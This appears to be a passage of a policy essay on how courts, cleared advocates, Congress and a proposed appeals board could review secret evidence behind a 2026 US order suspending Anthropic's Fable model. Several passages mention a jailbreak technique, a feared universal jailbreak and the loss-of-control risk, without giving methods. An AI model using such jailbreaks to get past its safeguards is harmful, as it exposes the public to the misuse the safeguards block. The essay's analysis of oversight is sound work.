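The usual objection to disclosure laws is their cost. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are much less burdensome than bans and that major developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Their reply is persuasive for registration and short reports, and even a thorough audit would cost little compared with training a leading model. It is less persuasive for smaller companies. That is a good reason to keep the revenue threshold for the heavier duties, but not for fines when a company hides an incident.

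Critics also fear that the evidence will lead to stricter rules later. It might, but Casper and colleagues point out that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people.

Leaks are a more serious worry. A government office that held detailed reports from every leading developer would attract spies, and a breach could expose several companies at once. The states reduce this risk mainly by collecting very little, which also limits what their officials can check. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicines routinely handle sensitive commercial records. AI regulators could leave the most dangerous files with the developer and inspect them there, as Illinois allows auditors to do.

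The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. California sends its reports to an emergency-services office and New York to a financial regulator, and neither is an obvious employer of AI specialists. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which could pay for such specialists. California's SB 53 includes no such charge.

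Auditors are scarce too. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature then dropped the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's later start for audits serves a similar purpose. A delay makes sense for audits, which need skilled people, but much less for preserving records, because nobody can audit a deleted log. Regulators could require developers to keep complete logs now and hire experts to read them later.

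## Courts, cleared advocates and lawmakers as reviewers

If a regulator restricts a model after reading a developer's logs, the developer may argue that the regulator misread them, and somebody else has to decide who is right. Judges have settled similar disputes for decades, over deportations, wiretaps and foreign takeovers, often when one side could not see the evidence.

### A judge reading alone

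In the simplest procedure, the government files two versions of its evidence. The public version has passages blacked out, and only the judges and their cleared staff may read the full version. The other side can answer only the public version. The judges read both versions, hear arguments and rule, sometimes giving part of their reasons in a sealed opinion.

Having someone outside the agency read the secret evidence can matter a great deal to the affected party. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died in it, and no judge read the report first. The Air Force later declassified the report, which described serious Air Force mistakes and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

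But a judge who doesn't hear from the other side sees only what the government files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. Page could have corrected some of the errors, but he didn't know about the applications. In a dispute over an AI model, the government might leave out a test showing that older models have the same capability, and the judge would have no reason to look for it.

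American judges are wary of relying on evidence that one side can't see. In 2024 Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. The government defended the law partly with classified filings. TikTok asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to reject them or appoint a special master to examine them. The court upheld the law that December, relying only on the public filings, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased his colleagues had not considered evidence hidden from TikTok's lawyers.

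So TikTok lost on evidence it could read. Yet the government had admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The judges accepted a forecast of what China might do, and gave it more weight because Congress and the president had made it. A court could likewise rely on published evidence of a model's hacking abilities to uphold an AI restriction, without reading the secret evidence. The government's claim to deference would be weaker if a single department had acted without a vote in Congress, as Commerce did in June.

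### The right to see the unclassified part

A company can sometimes force the government to hand over unclassified material. *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) describes how President Obama blocked the Chinese-owned Ralls Corporation's purchase of four wind farm projects on national security grounds. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had deprived Ralls of its property without due process.

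Ralls had already met the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign takeovers, and given it evidence. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* explains that the court thought this was not enough because Ralls didn't know what the committee's concerns were, so it could not address them or dispute the facts behind them. Anthropic was in much the same position on 12 June, when it could talk to officials but the letter it had received gave no specifics.

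The court required that, before a final decision, the government tell the company what it intends to do, give it "access to the unclassified evidence on which the official actor relied" (quoted by JD Supra), and let it respond.

The ruling still did not require the government to show Ralls any classified evidence, according to Jones Day (2014). Morgan Lewis adds that executive privilege may protect some unclassified papers too, and that the ruling did not let Ralls challenge the president's finding that the purchase was a threat. The official who made the original decision can therefore read the rebuttal and change nothing. Ralls settled in 2015 and gave up the wind farms.

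A developer relying on Ralls would also have to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Ralls owned its project companies under Oregon law, but the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could have answered that the June order also stopped it from serving foreigners inside the United States and from letting its own foreign staff use its models. Courts have since applied similar rules to official labels. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", because the listing damaged its reputation and barred it from some government contracts.

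As far as anyone outside government knows, Amazon's report on Fable was not classified. If Ralls applied, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic the report, or at least the parts Commerce relied on, and Anthropic would not have had to guess which report prompted the order.

### Cleared advocates and advisers

Britain has a procedure for the part that stays secret. Parliament created special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases and extended their use to most civil litigation in 2013. The procedure runs roughly like this:

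1. The minister asks the court to treat some material as closed because disclosing it would damage national security.
2. The Attorney General appoints a barrister with security clearance, who can talk freely to the affected party before reading the closed material.
3. Once the advocate has read it, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with that party.
4. In a closed hearing, the advocate argues for disclosing more of the material and challenges the rest, for instance by questioning the government's witnesses.
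5. The judge writes an open judgment, and usually a closed one as well.

The affected party gets a cleared advocate, whose job is to challenge the secret case, and may also get a summary of that case. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which severely limits a person's movements and contacts, must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A minister who refuses to disclose that much can't rely on the material. But British courts have not required such a summary in every kind of case, and they might not require one for a company that has lost a product.

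The procedure fails when only the client knows the answer. Suppose closed evidence shows that a model wrote a working exploit. The developer's engineers could say whether a second safeguard would have caught it, but the advocate can't ask them. Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed procedures were inherently unfair and that in practice they could not call expert witnesses. In an AI case, a cleared engineer from outside the company would help the advocate at least as much as a second barrister.

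The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security wiretaps, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to keep a panel of at least five cleared outsiders, who can be experts in communications technology as well as lawyers. When an application raises a new or significant question of law, the judge appoints one of them unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The adviser reads the application and files arguments, the government replies, and the judge decides.

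These advisers have no client, so they can argue for privacy in general but can't say how the target would respond. The judge also decides when to consult them. The Page applications probably looked routine, and no adviser examined them.

A developer with security clearance might not need a special advocate. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials could have shown classified evidence to a few cleared employees if the officials agreed that those employees needed to see it. Most smaller developers and customers lack this option, so they would benefit more from special advocates.

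### The lawsuits over Anthropic's models

A company that challenges a federal restriction normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the agency's records. The agency must produce those records. But Congress exempted nearly everything done under the Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind the June order, from this kind of review. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a Chinese textile company that had challenged its place on an export blacklist, partly because of this exemption.

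A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that officials violated the Constitution, and the Ralls court heard such a claim even though the law on foreign takeovers bars review of the president's decision. It can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers, but the Supreme Court in 2025 likened that argument to a "Hail Mary pass". Commerce also has an internal appeal to an under secretary, who in June would have had to overrule Secretary Lutnick, because Lutnick had signed the order himself.

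The claim about legal powers was stronger than usual in June, because Commerce had said for years that remote use of software was not an export. But a court hearing that claim would not have tested the evidence, because a judge can decide what "export" means without knowing whether a jailbreak works.

Legion, an Anthropic customer and start-up that makes litigation software, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Mayer Brown reports that Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's powers. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's complaint that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. Legion wanted the court to set the order aside and planned to ask for an early ruling barring enforcement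 in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic did not join the case and said it was grateful for the administration's partnership.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no judge ruled on it. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims.

Legion might have been able to continue its suit. In Ralls, the D.C. Circuit revived claims over CFIUS's interim orders even though the president's order had replaced them, because such short-lived orders would otherwise escape review. That reasoning fits an 18-day order well. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to pay lawyers to set a precedent, and Anthropic had to keep working with the department that had restricted it.

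Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Two courts reviewed the decision because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only because it sued. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic should have had a chance to correct the mistake before the Pentagon made its decision. The government had filed its entire record publicly, so a need for secrecy could hardly explain why it had not shown Anthropic the memo.

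On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, about two weeks after the first notice, and refused in June to reconsider. The majority reasoned that the lack of an earlier objection had not harmed Anthropic, because its later one had failed. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges also thought a hearing afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

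The reasoning about harm is not entirely convincing, because the objection failed before the same department that had made the decision. Officials are harder to persuade once they have announced that a company is a threat. The majority had a better answer to the mistake in the memo. Under the broader law it was applying, Anthropic's power to shape each new version of Claude was enough of a risk, whether or not it could reach the old ones. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

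If the ruling stands, officials who can show a need for speed may impose a restriction before disclosing the evidence for it. With a two-week delay, Anthropic would have received the evidence behind the June order on about 26 June, four days before Commerce lifted the order.

### What litigants lack besides documents

Reviewers may need more than access to the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies seven things that one side in an AI lawsuit often has and the other lacks: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A party with a copy of a model may still lack the money to run it or an independent expert who can interpret the results.

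They also describe a Catch-22 in which a court won't order a company to open its system until the other side shows why it needs access, which it can't show without access. They found that courts refused access in 21 of 24 legal proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. In one of the refusals, a California court relied partly on published studies of the program's accuracy. A New Jersey court later granted access after noticing that the program's developer had written six of the seven such studies it had before it. It could also draw on the history of a similar program, FST. An earlier court had ordered the release of FST's code, and a review found a design choice, missing from the documentation, that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

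In a dispute over a government restriction, the developer has the model, the engineers and the computers, and mainly lacks the government's file. A customer like Legion lacks nearly all of these. The developer holds most of them but isn't a party to the customer's case, so it has stronger legal protection against having to share them. The judge may be no better placed than the customer. To find out whether Amazon's technique was dangerous, a court would need someone to try it on several models, and judges don't usually have a budget for such tests.

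Cen and colleagues suggest that courts treat different kinds of access as partly interchangeable. A party that can't have the weights might manage with permission to query the model, enough computing power to do so thousands of times, and the relevant logs. Their proposed test for judges draws on proportionality and reasonable alternatives. In the June case, Amazon's report and paid access to a few rival models would have let an independent expert check Anthropic's main defence without seeing anything secret about Fable.

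Somebody also has to preserve the model. Anthropic replaced the safeguard at issue within about two weeks. Unless it kept a working copy of the old one, nobody could later repeat the test that alarmed officials. On the first day of a case, a court could order both sides to keep such copies, with little burden on either.

### Congress behind closed doors

Lawmakers can question officials about secret evidence in a closed briefing, held in a secure room. Only members and a few cleared staff attend, and nobody may repeat the classified parts outside. In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held such a briefing on TikTok and voted 50 to 0 for the TikTok bill the same day. Two senators then asked the administration to declassify what lawmakers had heard, so that the public could judge it.

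Congress can respond to a briefing by changing the law or cutting a department's budget. But its members depend on the officials' account of technical matters and can't check it with an engineer of their choosing. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent scientific advice. It can still ask the Government Accountability Office, which has cleared auditors, to examine a programme, though that usually takes months.

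Written notices may contain even less information than a briefing. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, the law required him to conclude that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain his decision to congressional committees. According to the California order, his letters did not describe any alternatives he had considered. The letters became part of the court record because Anthropic sued.

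Lawmakers who get no answer can try a subpoena. The four House members who asked Lutnick for his technical evaluations in June could only request them, because a subpoena needs the authority of a committee, which the majority party normally controls. An administration can also resist a subpoena. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021. Companies find it harder to refuse because they can't claim executive privilege, so a committee that wanted Amazon's report could have subpoenaed the company for it.

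Some lawmakers want a law requiring the government to test models, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", in Casar's words, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. That Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

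Secret evidence would still be an issue under a ban, because officials would have to decide whether a particular model was too powerful to control. They might not want to publish the test results they used, and the model's developer would probably dispute those results.

### Proposals for a power to block models

On 10 June 2026, Dario Amodei called for a legal power to restrict dangerous AI models, two days before Commerce restricted his own company's models. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that he wanted models to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed. The power would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI research. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) adds that he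 asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

He went further on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes an outline in which government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, and officials could stop a company from training or operating a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Developers would also assess the risks of internal models and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm.

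A guarantee against arbitrary decisions needs a procedure to enforce it. At a minimum, the developer should receive written notice with reasons, the order should expire by a fixed date unless officials renew it, and someone outside the department should hear an appeal. The Pentagon case shows why the appeal should be heard outside the department.

Holding a hearing first could be too slow in an emergency, because an attacker who has a universal jailbreak could act before the hearing ends. Aviation law, which Amodei holds up as a model, deals with a similar problem by letting the regulator act first. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. It has 60 days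 to decide the full appeal.

Such a rule gives officials a reason to call everything an emergency, and a board with five days may defer to them. Its members would need technical staff ready to run tests at once. CAISI has such people, but it is part of the Commerce Department, so it would be a poor choice to review the department's own orders.

An opinion column in The Blaze, *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), raises a different objection, that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this by exempting small developers. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, and only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Influence over standards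 is harder to prevent, since regulators will need advice from the few companies that understand the technology. A developer just above the threshold could also afford fewer appeals than Google could.

The same column points out that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. It says politicians should demand evidence before acting on new warnings. That is a good argument against giving officials an unchecked power, and a fairly good one for the kind of appeal described here.

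Critics on the other side told Common Dreams that Amodei's outline would not stop the most dangerous advances. Delay may be a bigger problem than either objection. Amodei wrote that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act. Until Congress acts, officials will probably keep using laws like the one behind the June order.

### The June order under such a process

Suppose Congress had already given Commerce this power, with the deadlines from aviation law. The dispute would have run like this:

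| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce suspends the models and gives written reasons | Amazon's findings, and a signed note of what each other company reported |
| 14 June | Last day for Anthropic to dispute the emergency | Its reply, with retests on other models |
| 19 June | A board outside Commerce rules on the emergency | Both sides' evidence, and tests by the board's own staff |
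| 11 August | The board decides the full appeal | The complete record, including any closed material |

If the board had found no emergency, the shutdown would have lasted about a week instead of 18 days. Its finding would have depended on which reason Commerce gave. Amazon's examples alone would probably not have been enough, because smaller models could reproduce them. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak would have made a much stronger case, and the board could have asked the institute directly how close it had come. Officials would have had to choose their reasons on the first day and defend them, whereas in June the public learned the reasons through unnamed sources.

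The reported suspicion about a Chinese-linked group would have gone to a closed hearing. A cleared advocate could have asked how officials knew the group had used this jailbreak, and whether it had got anything from Fable that a weaker model would have refused or failed to provide. If the answers were vague, the board could have given the suspicion little weight. If they were good, Anthropic might have lost without ever fully learning why, but the advocate would at least have argued its side.

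If written notes had been required, a rival that had to sign its warning would also have thought harder about exaggerating, but a cautious researcher might not have called at all. The board could reduce that risk by keeping callers' names from Anthropic while checking their interests itself.

A narrower order might not have helped customers much. The board could have limited the ban to the countries named in the export rule, but Anthropic still could not have told which users came from them, and might have shut both models down anyway. An order to block the specific technique would have been easier to follow, but as far as the public record shows, Anthropic's new classifier was not ready by 19 June. A ruling for Anthropic that day could have put Fable back on sale before the flaw was fixed. That would have done little harm if Anthropic was right about the flaw, but possibly a great deal if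 UK AISI was a few days from a universal jailbreak.
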